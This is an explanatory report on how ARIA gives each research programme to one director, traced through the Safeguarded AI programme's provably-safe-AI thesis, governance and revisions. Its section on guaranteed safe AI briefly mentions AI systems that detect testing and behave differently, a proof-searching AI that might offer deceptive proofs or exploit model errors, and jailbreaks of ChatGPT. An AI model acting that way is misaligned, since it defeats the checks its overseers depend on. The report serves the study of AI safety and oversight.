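# The single programme director model in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

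## How ARIA gives a research programme to one person

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds scientific research with a high chance of failure but large benefits if it works. It does no research of its own. It hires scientists and engineers as programme directors for a few years each, and lets each one design a research programme, choose the teams that carry it out and change it as it runs. A typical programme costs around £50m.

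Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme on ways of proving mathematically that an AI system will act safely, was one of ARIA's first programmes. It began as the vision of its founding director, David Dalrymple (known as "davidad"). In November 2025 he publicly changed his mind about a central part of the programme and cancelled it, and early in 2026, less than three years after the programme began, he handed over to Nora Ammann. This history makes it a useful case for asking what a public funder gains and risks by relying on one person's judgement.

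### Why the government created ARIA

The model came from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which was founded in 1958 and funded ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Brightwell's *Thinking allowed* traces the British version to Dominic Cummings, who argued for it on his blog before he became chief adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson. The March 2020 Budget committed £800m to the idea.

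A year later ministers published their reasons in the UK government's policy statement *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021). Researchers had told them that layers of approval and review, however well meant, were stifling inventive work. Government spending rules made this worse because they generally require fixed objectives and forecast benefits before any money is spent, and nobody can forecast the benefits of research whose outcome is unknown. Ministers considered putting the new body inside UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella organisation that then spent about £8bn a year on research. They decided against it because they wanted ARIA to fund science in ways that UKRI's governance did not permit. They were mainly concerned with how to fund research, and left the choice of field open.

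The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act became law in February 2022, and ARIA was legally established on 25 January 2023. According to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2023-24* (2024), the agency began with about £800m for the five years to 2025–26. It spent £8.6m in its first fourteen months and £30.7m in 2024–25, then £152.3m in 2025–26 as the first programmes got under way. The Act allows ARIA to give particular weight to research with a high risk of failure, and the government may not dissolve the agency in its first ten years.

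The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) sponsors ARIA, passing on the agency's grant and answering to Parliament for issuing it. Under DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement*, the agency has "maximum autonomy over its research and project choice", as well as over its procedures and culture. ARIA decides which programmes to run, and people with relevant technical expertise decide which projects get money. Under the UK government's *ARIA independence agreement*, too, ministers do not direct funding choices.

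Most public bodies need approval from above for each large project, but ARIA had to clear only one business case with the Treasury for its whole first multi-year settlement. Like other bodies, it must ask before any spending that is "novel, contentious or repercussive" (repercussive means likely to cause costs elsewhere in government), but the agreement exempts novel or contentious research. Without that exemption, the rule might have covered nearly everything ARIA does.

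The Secretary of State makes ARIA's grant and may attach conditions to it, appoints the chair and most of the non-executive board members, and can give ARIA directions on grounds of national security. A minister whose only objection was that a programme was scientifically misguided could argue for a smaller grant next time or look for a new chair, but could not, under these terms, order ARIA to close the programme. DSIT and ARIA had until January 2026 to review the agreement. DSIT's page for the agreement, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023), lists no change after 20 April 2023.

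### The ARPA model

This way of funding research, through directors who serve a limited term and have wide discretion, is called the ARPA model, after DARPA's original name. Other American agencies use it too, including the energy agency ARPA-E, where ARIA's founding chief executive, Ilan Gur, was once a programme director.

The UK government described the programme director's role in 2021, using DARPA's title of "programme manager". One person leads each programme according to their own scientific or technological vision, and every project must serve the programme's aims. The director serves a fixed term, three to five years in the original plan. The director picks the projects, and ministers left ARIA's leadership to decide whether peer review should play any role. Once projects are funded, the director manages them actively, visiting research sites weekly or monthly. The work is much like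 that of a product manager in an industrial laboratory, who brings different specialists together to make one product. The director can also stop a project quickly and move its money elsewhere.

These parts of the model depend on each other. Freedom to stop a project is of little use to a funder who sees only an annual report, so it requires close contact with the project. Wide discretion is easier to accept when the person holding it will leave in a few years. None of this shows that the model produces better research, and the American agencies have so far produced more evidence on that question than ARIA has.

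In a conventional funding call, a committee drafts the text, which tends to cover what its members can agree on. Outside specialists score each proposal on its merits, and a panel ranks them and funds down the list until the money runs out. Nobody has the job of making the winning projects fit together, and a grant normally runs to its end. This method protects applicants from one person's favourites and blind spots, but it disadvantages ideas that split the reviewers, because a proposal with two enthusiasts and two sceptics will usually rank below one that everybody quite likes. Gur wanted such disagreement. In the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), he said that ARIA might be on to something if half the experts polled called a programme brilliant and half called it a waste. Unanimous praise would worry him, since somebody else would probably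 be funding the work already.

### A director's job from recruitment to exit

ARIA opened its first call for directors in February 2023, held a day for finalists in May and had its first cohort in post by October. A colleague of Gur's had interviewed around 60 people who lead innovation elsewhere to find out what qualities to look for. Brightwell reports that these included creativity, adaptability and the ability to bring others along. ARIA first asked applicants what they would do with £50m to change the future of the UK. It appointed eight people to cover seven areas of research, with two Cambridge physicists sharing one. Some chose areas far from their training. Jacques Carolan, for example, used to build quantum computers and chose to work on technology for the brain. Dalrymple came from a research fellowship in AI safety at Oxford and stayed much closer to his previous field.

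Pay was part of the offer. In September 2022, the Chancellor agreed that ARIA could exceed the Treasury's senior pay thresholds in 24 posts for ten years. Twenty of those posts are for programme managers, scientific staff or heads of unit.

A new director first defines an "opportunity space", ARIA's name for a broad area of research within which it may later set up one or more programmes. The area has to matter a great deal to society, receive little attention relative to its importance, and look ripe for a breakthrough. The director publishes a description of the area, talks to researchers and revises the description. Gur told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that ARIA added this stage so that directors would not take a speculative first step in an unproductive direction. The director can also make small awards within the space, called opportunity seeds, to try out ideas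 before or alongside the main programme.

The director then narrows the area down to a programme thesis, a public document in which the director explains what the programme will try to show, why, and how the money will be spent. The thesis needs a definite target. Suraj Bramhavar, who runs a programme on computer hardware for AI, chose a thousandfold cut in cost after learning from large AI companies that an improvement of that size would make them rethink their suppliers and investments. Directors publish their theses for comment and hold workshops around them. At a workshop on plant biology, Gur asked some 65 participants how many others in the room they knew, and most knew fewer than five. He took this as a sign that the programme was bringing together people who would not otherwise have met.

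Approval comes next, and ARIA allocates no money to a programme before it. Gur described an internal review with four tests:

- whether success would have a reasonable chance of being transformative;
- whether the programme differs from what others already fund;
- whether it is clear enough for applicants to know what they are applying to;
- whether its design is responsible as regards regulation, ethics and effects on society.

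Under ARIA's ethics policy of April 2024, the agency's leadership and external evaluators consider the programme director's own assessment of social benefits and risks before every approval (policy enclosed in ARIA, 2025).

After approval, the director issues calls for proposals. Under ARIA's rules for selecting projects (ARIA, 2024), applicants first send a concept paper of up to three pages and hear whether a full proposal looks worthwhile. At least three experts besides the director, including two from outside ARIA, then review each full proposal. Their scores are advisory, and no reviewer can advance or reject an applicant. The director weighs the scores, puts together the set of projects that looks best for the programme as a whole, and defends it at a selection meeting. A director with a conflict of interest does not see the proposal concerned, and another director leads its evaluation.

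ARIA calls the researchers and teams it funds "Creators". They work in universities, companies and non-profits, and a few work as individuals. The terms are generous by British standards. ARIA pays the full cost of the research, and according to its *How we work*, it generally asks for no matching money and keeps no rights over inventions. In return, Creators accept that the programme director sets technical goals, follows progress through quarterly reports and direct contact, and may redirect a team or end its project. When asked what would happen to a hardware project that seemed likely to achieve a hundredfold improvement instead of a thousandfold one, Gur said Bramhavar would decide.

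A director usually serves for three years, with a possible two more, and then leaves, as ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains. Kathleen Fisher, a former DARPA manager who succeeded Gur as chief executive in February 2026, argues there that a time limit forces people to be bold and decisive. Gur had told the peers that a director with no long-term career at ARIA has no reason to make decisions that please a boss, which is perhaps a stronger argument. He also thought that a scientist's assumptions harden after a few years and that a fast-moving field needs new ones. He accepted that knowledge can get lost in each changeover.

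A second cohort of programme directors arrived in April 2025. ARIA planned to open applications in August 2026 for a third cohort, which would start in May 2027. By 2026 it had about 16 directors and expected to reach 24 or 25, each running at least one programme of 20 to 30 projects. These numbers come from ARIA's *Programmatic + Operational Support Partner RFP* (2026), a set of answers for firms bidding to supply support staff.

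One director could not run 30 contracts alone, so an outside firm provides "programme specialists", who help to design programmes, organise workshops, negotiate contracts and answer Creators' questions. The firm also runs an office that tracks quality and risk across all the programmes. ARIA tells the specialists to push back and propose better ways of working, but the directors remain the "ultimate decision-makers" for their programmes. A programme may also have senior technical staff. Before Ammann became Safeguarded AI's director, she was its science and technology lead and had helped to shape it from the start. ARIA itself had 86 staff at the end of March 2026, up from 37 two years earlier.

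### Who can formally decide what

Under ARIA's 2024 selection rules, the director recommends which applicants to encourage to write full proposals and which proposals to select, and the chief executive approves both decisions. "Ultimate decision-maker" therefore overstates the director's formal position. How much the approval requirement restrains a director depends on how often a chief executive withholds approval, and ARIA gives no figure for that in its governance statements.

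The table sets out the formal position, based on DSIT's framework agreement, ARIA's selection rules, the evidence given to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, and ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026).

| Office | What the holder can decide | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Programme director | Defines the opportunity space, writes the thesis, recommends which proposals to fund, and redirects or discontinues projects | Needs the chief executive's approval for the choice of projects; steps aside where there is a conflict of interest |
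| Chief technology officer (June 2025 to March 2026 only) | Oversees technical quality and helps to assess and select programmes | Has no published power to approve or veto a programme alone |
| Chief executive | Approves the selection of projects; answers for the proper use of public money as accounting officer | Follows the board's direction except in very exceptional circumstances |
| Board | Agrees the yearly plan and the agency's appetite for risk; oversees the executives | Does not directly intervene in decisions on individual programmes |
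| Secretary of State | Makes the grant, appoints the chair and most non-executive members, gives directions on national security | Does not direct funding choices |

ARIA does not appear to have published a rule on who approves a whole programme and its budget. Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, told the peers that the board had chosen to stay out of individual programme decisions because it considered strong oversight of the executives to be strong oversight of the programmes. In its latest annual report, ARIA refers to minimum standards for programme approval "at Exec level", which suggests that the executive team approves programmes. That team had five members in March 2026 and meets every two weeks. The board did discuss programme updates and budgets during the year, but the governance statements for 2023–24 and 2025–26 don't name a person or committee that signs off a programme's budget, or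 give a sum above which a budget must go to the board.

The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* allows ARIA to delegate any of its functions to one of its members, an authorised member of staff or a committee, on whatever terms it chooses. ARIA therefore decides how much authority a programme director has, and can widen or narrow it without going back to Parliament.

The 2021 policy statement had given a more specific illustration, using a hypothetical engineer with a plan for a personal flying machine. She would get £50,000 to develop a proposal and then £20m over five years, and each of her decisions would need approval from both the director of her technical office and the chief executive. ARIA began without technical office directors. In March 2024 its executive team consisted of Gur, a chief finance and operating officer, a chief product officer and a chief of staff. Any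 technical challenge to the first cohort's theses from within that team presumably came mostly from Gur, alongside outside evaluators.

In its first annual report, ARIA listed directors becoming dissatisfied and leaving as one of its top three strategic risks. By 2025–26, two of the three were new: "programme selection and challenge", and portfolio management that was "too passive". ARIA reported that it had recruited a chief technology officer, Antony Rowstron, and tightened its standards for approving programmes to address the first. It introduced yearly reviews of each programme to address the second. In March 2026 Rowstron moved to a post on the use of AI in science, and ARIA was then recruiting a chief science and technology officer. ARIA seems to have worried at first about keeping its directors, and later about whether anyone was questioning them enough. It approved Safeguarded AI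 in the earlier period.

### Safeguarded AI in dates

- **February 2023:** ARIA opens its first call for programme directors.
- **October 2023:** Dalrymple takes up his post with the first cohort.
- **February 2024:** Dalrymple publishes the first thesis.
- **November 2025:** Dalrymple cancels the Machine Learning area, one of the programme's three parts.
- **February 2026:** Fisher succeeds Gur as ARIA's chief executive.
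- **Early 2026:** Dalrymple hands the programme over to Ammann.
- **May 2026:** Ammann publishes the second thesis.

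## Turning one researcher's agenda into a programme thesis

When ARIA appointed Dalrymple, it largely chose the programme's approach as well, because he already had a plan. ARIA does not ask applicants for a finished plan, and Fisher's *Become an ARIA Programme Director* tells candidates for the third cohort that they need imagination and judgement instead. Dalrymple posted his plan online in December 2022, two months before ARIA advertised its first directorships, and kept refining it in public while ARIA was choosing its first cohort. By ARIA's account, he had spent five years working out how mathematics could guarantee that AI systems are reliable. When ARIA named its first directors in September 2023, Wonkhe, a British higher education news site, described his subject as mathematical approaches to guaranteeing safe AI.

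### From blog posts to an opportunity space

Dalrymple, writing as davidad in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), asked how people could build an AI powerful enough to end the period of acute danger from AI without creating a worse danger. He wanted to divide up work that a single neural network might otherwise do in one opaque step. Some AI systems would help scientists write a mathematical model of the world, piece by piece, and others would help people express what they want in the same formal language. Another system would search for a plan that does well in the model, and a checking program would establish limits on how badly the plan could go. Representatives of the people affected would then decide whether to carry it out.

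The plan depended on four hypotheses:

- that people can build a world model that is accurate enough for the purpose and that human experts still understand;
- that an understandable list of conditions can rule out catastrophe without a full account of human values;
- that developers can train AI systems whose behaviour a formally verified program can bound, and can do it soon enough to matter;
- that developers can train AI systems to finish a task and stop by a set time.

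According to *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), Dalrymple compared ruling out catastrophe without a full account of values to protecting one's hearing by keeping music below 80 decibels, which requires no knowledge of music. He considered all four hypotheses plausible. If one was false, he expected this to come to light before anyone deployed the system, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. By this reasoning, a funder who backed the plan would lose money and time if it failed, but do little harm.

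Kolly and Segerie wrote their explanation in April 2023 after discussions with Dalrymple, who proofread it and drafted much of its annex. The roadmap in the annex began with academic experiments in 2023, including a toy version of the method for electricity grids. AI companies would start their own projects by the end of that year and make a formal commitment in 2024 or 2025, encouraged by a position paper with famous co-authors. By 2029, an international consortium would be building the full system. Kolly and Segerie called the plan crazy, though they thought the problem was crazily hard too. They also considered the plan "heavily tied to the vision of its inventor". In a later review, one of them judged that the ARIA job had let Dalrymple skip ahead, since he could now fund the early research himself and no longer had to persuade companies to begin it.

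By August 2023 Dalrymple had worked out his agenda in more detail. *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) proposes an answer to each of thirteen known difficulties. People would audit the specification, because no team could check a plan devised by a superhuman system. A powerful AI system would search for a proof that the plan meets the specification, and a formally verified program would check the proof. The proof would put an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe, because nobody can know enough about the world to prove that an unlucky coincidence will never cause one.

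Dalrymple published his opportunity space, *Mathematics for Safe AI*, on 23 November 2023, less than two months after he took up his post. He titled the full text *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI* and based the space on three beliefs (Dalrymple, 2023). One is that future AI will be powerful enough to transform or threaten civilisation, so society needs ways of certifying it that do not yet exist. The others are that proof is a better foundation for certification than testing, and that researchers should begin building world models that people can audit.

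A researcher who shared only the belief about AI's power might have proposed better tests, or ways of reading the internal workings of neural networks, but the other two beliefs leave little room for such proposals. As evidence for his choice, Dalrymple noted that fewer than 0.4% of papers at leading AI conferences mentioned proof or similar methods, which made the field look neglected, and that verification tools had begun to work on neural networks with more than 100 million parameters. But the choice can also be traced through the bibliography, which includes his list of safety problems, a post on world models that he had written with Owen Lynch, and Kolly and Segerie's explanation of his plan.

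Dalrymple had picked his direction a year before he reached the opportunity-space stage, though the stage could still expose that choice to criticism. At the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, participants started from five mathematical questions drafted in advance and added seven of their own. All twelve are about how to build the languages for models and proofs, rather than whether this is the right way to make AI safe.

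Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, then turned the agenda into a programme. Most of the parts carried over.

| Element | Posts of 2022 and 2023 | First thesis |
|---|---|---|
| World model | AI assistants draft it in small pieces and people review them | The same |
| Uncertainty | Probabilities, with ranges where nobody can justify a single figure | The same |
| Safety specification | Absence of catastrophe, plus a few limited tasks | Ceilings on the probability of harm, set for each application |
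| Checking | Untrusted AI finds the proof and a verified program checks it | The same |
| Say for those affected | Stakeholders bargain over plans and approve deployment | Stakeholders deliberate about acceptable risk and approve deployment |
| System in use | One high-level system that directs many narrow ones | Separate controllers for particular systems, such as a power grid |

The main change was in scale. Dalrymple had wanted a model of the world broad enough to end the acute danger from AI, and he thought it would still cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. In the thesis he asked for models of single systems, which a programme lasting a few years might be able to build, and kept the larger goal for the long term. In March 2024 he added a note to his 2022 post saying that the thesis had made it largely out of date, but that he still considered Safeguarded AI an open agency architecture.

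### Guaranteed safe AI

Other researchers had similar ideas. The physicist Max Tegmark had published his own proposal for provably safe systems with Steve Omohundro, and Dalrymple wrote in a comment under the forum post *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture* that he and Tegmark had discussed the similarities between their ideas. Three months after the first thesis, the position paper from the roadmap, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), gave the whole family of approaches a name and a definition. Its 17 co-authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Ammann and two of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

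Dalrymple and colleagues start from the weakness of testing, which can find faults in an AI system but cannot show that none remain. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. They compare AI today with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory.

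A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which developers construct from three components.

The first component is a world model, a mathematical description of the system's environment and how the system's actions change it. The model has to represent both unknowns that have a defensible probability, such as the failure rate of a well-studied machine part, and unknowns that don't, such as what a hostile person will do next. Economists call the second kind Knightian uncertainty. Dalrymple handles it by using a set of probability distributions instead of one and requiring the guarantee to hold for the worst of them. The model should cover every future effect that bears on safety. Where it simplifies, it should preferably allow more outcomes than could really occur.

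A safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, which might include a limit on how often an accident of a given size may happen in a year. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to settle such limits through collective deliberation where possible. They accept that concepts such as "harm" and "cause" are hard to formalise in general, although engineers can often define them for a particular setting.

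The verifier then establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the most demanding case, it produces a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a simple program can check. Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. For example, splitting a huge number into its prime factors is hard, but multiplying the factors to confirm the result is easy. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker guarantees, such as an estimate of risk that approaches the right answer with more computing time.

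### The gatekeeper workflow

In the first thesis, Dalrymple proposed a method, which he called the gatekeeper, for producing all this with help from AI. Developers start with a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models available, and further train separate copies of it for different jobs. The work then goes through six stages.

1. People with a stake in the system discuss its risks and benefits with one copy, which turns their conclusions into a draft safety specification.
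2. Other copies draft parts of the world model from conversations with scientists, published papers and measurements.
3. A version control system stores the specification and the model and records each change, as similar software does for programmers. People audit every change.
4. Developers turn a further copy into the autonomous system that will do the job. They train it by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial, error and reward, and they reward behaviour that is easy to verify as well as good performance.
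5. Another AI system searches for a proof that the autonomous system meets the specification, and writes the proof out as a certificate.
6. A proof checker, itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the certificate. The operator deploys the autonomous system only if the checker accepts.

If a failed search turns up a situation in which the system would break the specification, developers can add that situation to the training data and try again.

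People have to understand the world model and the specification, so Dalrymple limited the AI assistants that draft them to roughly human ability. He allowed the proof-searching system to be far more capable than any person, because nobody needs to trust it. If its proof is wrong or deceptive, the checker should reject the certificate. The system could still exploit an error in the world model, because a proof that rests on a false assumption can pass the checker. Safety therefore depends heavily on the people who audit the model.

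### The safety condition, worked through for a power grid

In an ordinary evaluation, testers put a finite set of questions to an AI model, estimate how often its answers are unsafe, and release it if the rate is low enough. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke unsafe behaviour, and the developer releases the model if they fail. Neither method covers what users might do outside the test. Dalrymple wanted a stronger condition, which in slightly simplified notation is:

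for every C in I: P(unsafe trajectory | the AI system runs in C) ≤ p

C is one set of initial conditions, and I is the possibly infinite set of all plausible ones. A trajectory is the whole course of events that follows, so the requirement covers what happens along the way as well as the final state. The ceiling p is the highest acceptable probability of an unsafe trajectory, and it must hold for each C separately.

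The thesis also includes an example of a specification for harm:

P(for some person v: v is harmed with the AI controller, and v is not harmed if the AI does nothing) < 10⁻⁴

Applying it means comparing two imagined runs of the world model with the same weather, equipment failures and other chance events. The AI controller acts in the first run and does nothing in the second. A case counts against the controller only if someone is harmed in the first run who would have been unharmed in the second. The probability of such a case must be less than one in 10,000. The idea goes back to the 2022 post, in which Dalrymple wanted to score only the difference made by the AI's own actions.

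Under this formula, the controller gets no credit for people it saves, so a run in which it protects a thousand people and injures one who would otherwise have been safe still counts as a violation. A run that injures one person counts the same as a run that injures a million. Distinguishing between them would require further specifications, with lower ceilings for larger accidents.

The first application that Dalrymple suggested is managing power supply and demand in real time. Suppose that an AI controller decides every few seconds how much power each generator and battery should supply. The world model describes the network, electricity demand, the weather and how equipment fails. The operator wants the probability that the controller causes a harmful blackout on any given day to be at most 10⁻⁴. "Doing nothing" needs a careful definition, because if it meant that nobody managed the grid,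 blackouts would occur anyway and almost no harm would count against the AI. A sensible baseline would be keeping the existing control system.

Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 days of operation without a failure, or 82 years. If the true probability of failure were exactly 10⁻⁴ per day, the chance of n days in a row without a failure would be (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ, which drops below 5% when n reaches about 30,000. A single failure would raise the requirement to roughly 47,000 days. A simulator could get through these trials quickly, but the result would then depend on a model of the grid, just as a proof does.

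Even 30,000 trials without a failure support a conclusion only about the kinds of days the operator sampled. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble. Its record may stop being a good guide if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. New batteries, solar panels and electric cars could similarly change demand on the grid.

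Testing also normally measures an average failure rate. A controller might fail on a tenth of the days when a certain weather pattern occurs, and never at any other time. If the pattern occurs on one day in 1,000, the controller's average failure rate is one in 10,000, which just meets the ceiling. But once the pattern has set in, the probability of failure is one in ten, a thousand times higher than Dalrymple's condition allows. An operator who tested the controller only in mild years might never see it fail.

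A proof would cover that weather pattern and every other condition in the model, including those that have never occurred. The proof search would probably have to break the problem into smaller statements. The thesis gives their general form: if one part of the system meets some condition now, the probability that it meets another condition at a later time lies within a stated range. For example, if the grid's frequency is close to 50 hertz now, the probability that it stays within safe limits for the next minute might be at least some given figure. The certificate would show how these statements combine into a ceiling for the whole day.

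All of this holds only in the model. If the modellers assumed that batteries fail independently, and a faulty software update then switched off thousands at once, the city could lose power even though the theorem would still be correct. A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post doubted that anyone could build good enough models for the full plan.

Dalrymple had two protections in mind besides human audit. One was software that compares incoming data with the model while the system runs and warns the operator when they diverge. The other was a backup controller that saves little money but is very good at returning the grid to a safe state. Before each action, a fast verifier checks that the backup could still very likely recover the grid afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over at once, since the previous check has already shown that recovery is possible from the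 present state. As long as the grid starts in a recoverable state, each approved action leaves it in another one, and engineers can use this to prove that the whole arrangement is safe. That safety still depends on the model, because the verifier uses it to determine which states are recoverable.

### Three claims to refute

Dalrymple organised the programme around three claims that a sceptic might make, and gave each area the task of refuting one of them.

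| Area | Claim to refute | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling (then called Scaffolding) | Nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world | A tool with which experts who are not mathematicians can build models and specifications of their own systems |
| Machine Learning | Even with such a specification, AI that provably meets it could not compete economically | In simulation, a trained controller with verified safety bounds that performs better and copes better with shocks than uncertified rivals |
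| Applications | Even if such AI existed, the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead | An organisation that uses such a system in real production |

The Tooling area also had to make models from different fields work together. For example, a lockdown during an epidemic changes electricity demand, so a model of the disease should connect to a model of the grid.

These targets are useful to a funder because each demonstration could visibly fail. Dalrymple thought success in any one area would make the programme worthwhile, and success in all three would reveal a practical path to safe transformative AI. He wanted the programme to end with a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

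Going from one narrow domain to advanced AI in general is a large step, and Dalrymple's criteria for choosing domains made it larger. He looked for problems that scientists already understand in principle, that are not too sensitive to small changes in starting conditions, and that are difficult mainly because they have many interacting parts. A power grid fits this description well. These criteria made an early success more likely, but that success would reveal little about domains without an established science, such as how an AI system might manipulate its users.

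### The theory of change

The demonstrations were also supposed to change how companies and governments behave. In the most ambitious version of his theory of change, Dalrymple hoped to bring about a worldwide scientific consensus on four points:

- that there is a feasible way to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees;
- that such systems could eventually defend humanity against rogue AIs well enough to make the risk acceptable;
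- that this would take less than 15 years;
- that meanwhile the guaranteed systems would deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI.

If the main players believed all this, he argued, they could agree to follow the safe path, because the agreement would be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own choice.

He supported the argument with a simple game in an appendix. Two players, who might be rival companies or states, each choose between safe design and mainstream AI development. The best outcome, winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out well, is worth 1, and an accident is worth 0 to both players. Dalrymple assumed a 50% chance of an accident under mainstream development and a 0.6% chance under safe design. A player who chooses safe design against a mainstream rival wins the race 5% of the time. A player who loses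 the race gets 10% of the winner's value if the rival's mainstream AI turns out well, but at least 99% if the rival chose safe design, because Dalrymple expected the developers of a safe design to share its benefits.

Safe design has a cost, since for T years the players earn only a fraction α₀ of what unconstrained AI would bring. After that they earn the full amount. The share of total value that they keep is

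α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

where γ discounts later years. Dalrymple took a discount rate of 5.33% a year from American interest rates at the time, so that γ = 1/1.0533. For the situation after a successful programme he used T = 10 years and α₀ = 16.9%, which gives α ≈ 0.66.

If both players choose mainstream AI, there is a 50% chance of avoiding an accident. In that case each player gets 1 or 0.10 with equal probability, so the expected payoff is about 0.28 each. If both choose safe design, each can expect about 0.66. If only one chooses mainstream AI, that player wins 95% of the time but has an accident in half of those cases, for an expected payoff of 0.51. The safe player's expected payoff is 0.08.

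| Payoff to a player who chooses | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by matching the rival's choice. If the rival chooses safe design, matching yields 0.66 rather than 0.51, and if the rival chooses mainstream, it yields 0.28 rather than 0.08. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both choose safe design and one where both choose mainstream. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each go after a hare if they doubt the other's commitment. With these payoffs, a player should choose safe design only if the rival is at least about 57% likely to do the same. A successful programme would therefore make cooperation rational only for players who had enough reason to trust each other.

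The programme was supposed to work by changing beliefs about T and α₀. Dalrymple put the prevailing belief at 30 years for T and 3% for α₀, values at which joint restraint has a lower payoff than racing. He hoped success would shift the belief to 13 years and 6%, where the stag hunt begins to apply. His summary of the thresholds, under 15 years and over 5%, is slightly looser than his own formula allows. With α₀ at 5%, cooperation is an equilibrium only if T is about 14 years or less.

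A more serious weakness is the 50% probability of an accident. Dalrymple chose this value as "minimally confident", using a mathematical argument that someone with no information should give equal weight to an accident and a good outcome, rather than deriving it from evidence about AI. If the probability falls below about 34% and the other assumptions stay the same, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would be better off if both chose safe design, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Dalrymple charted how the result changes with this probability, but he used a discount rate of 1%, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. So the programme could have met all its technical goals and still left rivals with good reason to race, if they thought mainstream AI was fairly safe.

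Dalrymple later gave up on this route. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he argued that global coordination around safe AI was no longer plausible.

### How the areas fit together

Because one person had worked out the whole plan, the areas could share a design from the beginning. The first thesis diagrams where the areas meet and describes much of what would pass between them. In the Tooling area, mathematicians would define a language for models, specifications and proofs, and software developers would build the database and proof checker on top of it. A training program from the Machine Learning area could submit a neural network with its proof and receive either an acceptance or an example of what was wrong. Other Tooling teams would build the screens a grid engineer could use to inspect the model. Applications teams would create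 the tests for judging the Machine Learning area's results. Dalrymple also planned quarterly workshops where teams on either side of an interface would agree on data formats.

He fitted the ownership rules to the same design. Tooling would be open source, partly because he imagined that rival developers or countries might one day use it to check each other's safety certificates, which would help with the problem of trust in the stag hunt. Machine Learning work would take place under strict security, because a method for making AI systems reliably meet any specification would also help people with harmful specifications. Applications teams could keep their products as ordinary commercial property.

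A conventional panel would have struggled to produce this design, because nobody would have been in charge of how the projects fit together. But the design also made the areas depend on each other. The Machine Learning area needed a language and a checker from Tooling, and Applications needed both. When Dalrymple cancelled the Machine Learning area in November 2025, he had to reconsider what the tools were for. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes a broader toolkit as the new priority.

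All three areas also depended on the assumption that people can write world models good enough to support a useful proof. Some of the tools would be useful even if this were wrong, since software developers also need proof checkers. But the programme included no rival approach to AI safety in case Dalrymple's failed, though a panel with mixed opinions would probably have funded one.

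## Testing the thesis before the money is committed

Dalrymple was the sole named author of the first thesis, so ARIA needed other people to look for his mistakes. It reviewed the thesis internally, and also published it and asked for comments. Heitzig (2024), in *ARIA's Programme on Safeguarded AI*, told a mailing list for social choice researchers about the thesis on 31 January 2024, when it was published. Social choice theory studies how groups combine their members' preferences, and Dalrymple had told Heitzig that he wanted to work with researchers in the field.

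ARIA left little time for objections before its first funding decisions. *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59m over four years and a first call worth £3.5m. According to ARIA's *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards*, applicants for theoretical work in the Tooling area would hear the result on 10 July 2024, a little over five months after publication. But the first call made up only about 6% of the budget, so ARIA could still act on the most detailed public criticism, which arrived from August 2024 onwards.

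### What the consultation changed

ARIA issued two minor revisions of the thesis, v1.1 and v1.2. In v1.1, Dalrymple reported one change of plan. In v1.0 he had scheduled the first Applications call after all the others. After comments about the risk that the methods would not suit real uses, he moved it to second place, straight after the call for theory. People who knew about power grids or clinical trials could then tell the toolmakers what they needed while the designs could still change.

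Dalrymple made larger changes in v1.2.

| Subject | v1.1 | v1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Learning area | Four subareas, probably within one institution | One award to one organisation, with four technical objectives |
| Standard of guarantee | A proven ceiling on the probability of harm | A proven ceiling, or an estimate that approaches the right answer with more computing |
| Deliberation about acceptable risk | Part of the Machine Learning area, which would work in secret | Part of the Tooling area, where two to four social science teams would publish openly |
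| Work with other countries | No section of its own | Joint workshops, research visits, working groups and agreements to share information |

The new standard of guarantee was the most important of these changes. In the power grid example, the daily probability of a harmful blackout must be no higher than one in 10,000. A proof would show that the probability in the model is within that limit. An estimate might be one in 12,000 after a week of computing when the right answer is one in 6,000, and nobody could tell how far off it still was. Dalrymple wanted such estimates to include a search for the worst case, and he preferred methods with a known margin of error. He said he would like AI systems to do the hard work of finding proofs, but he was unsure this was feasible, so he wanted to explore an alternative in parallel.

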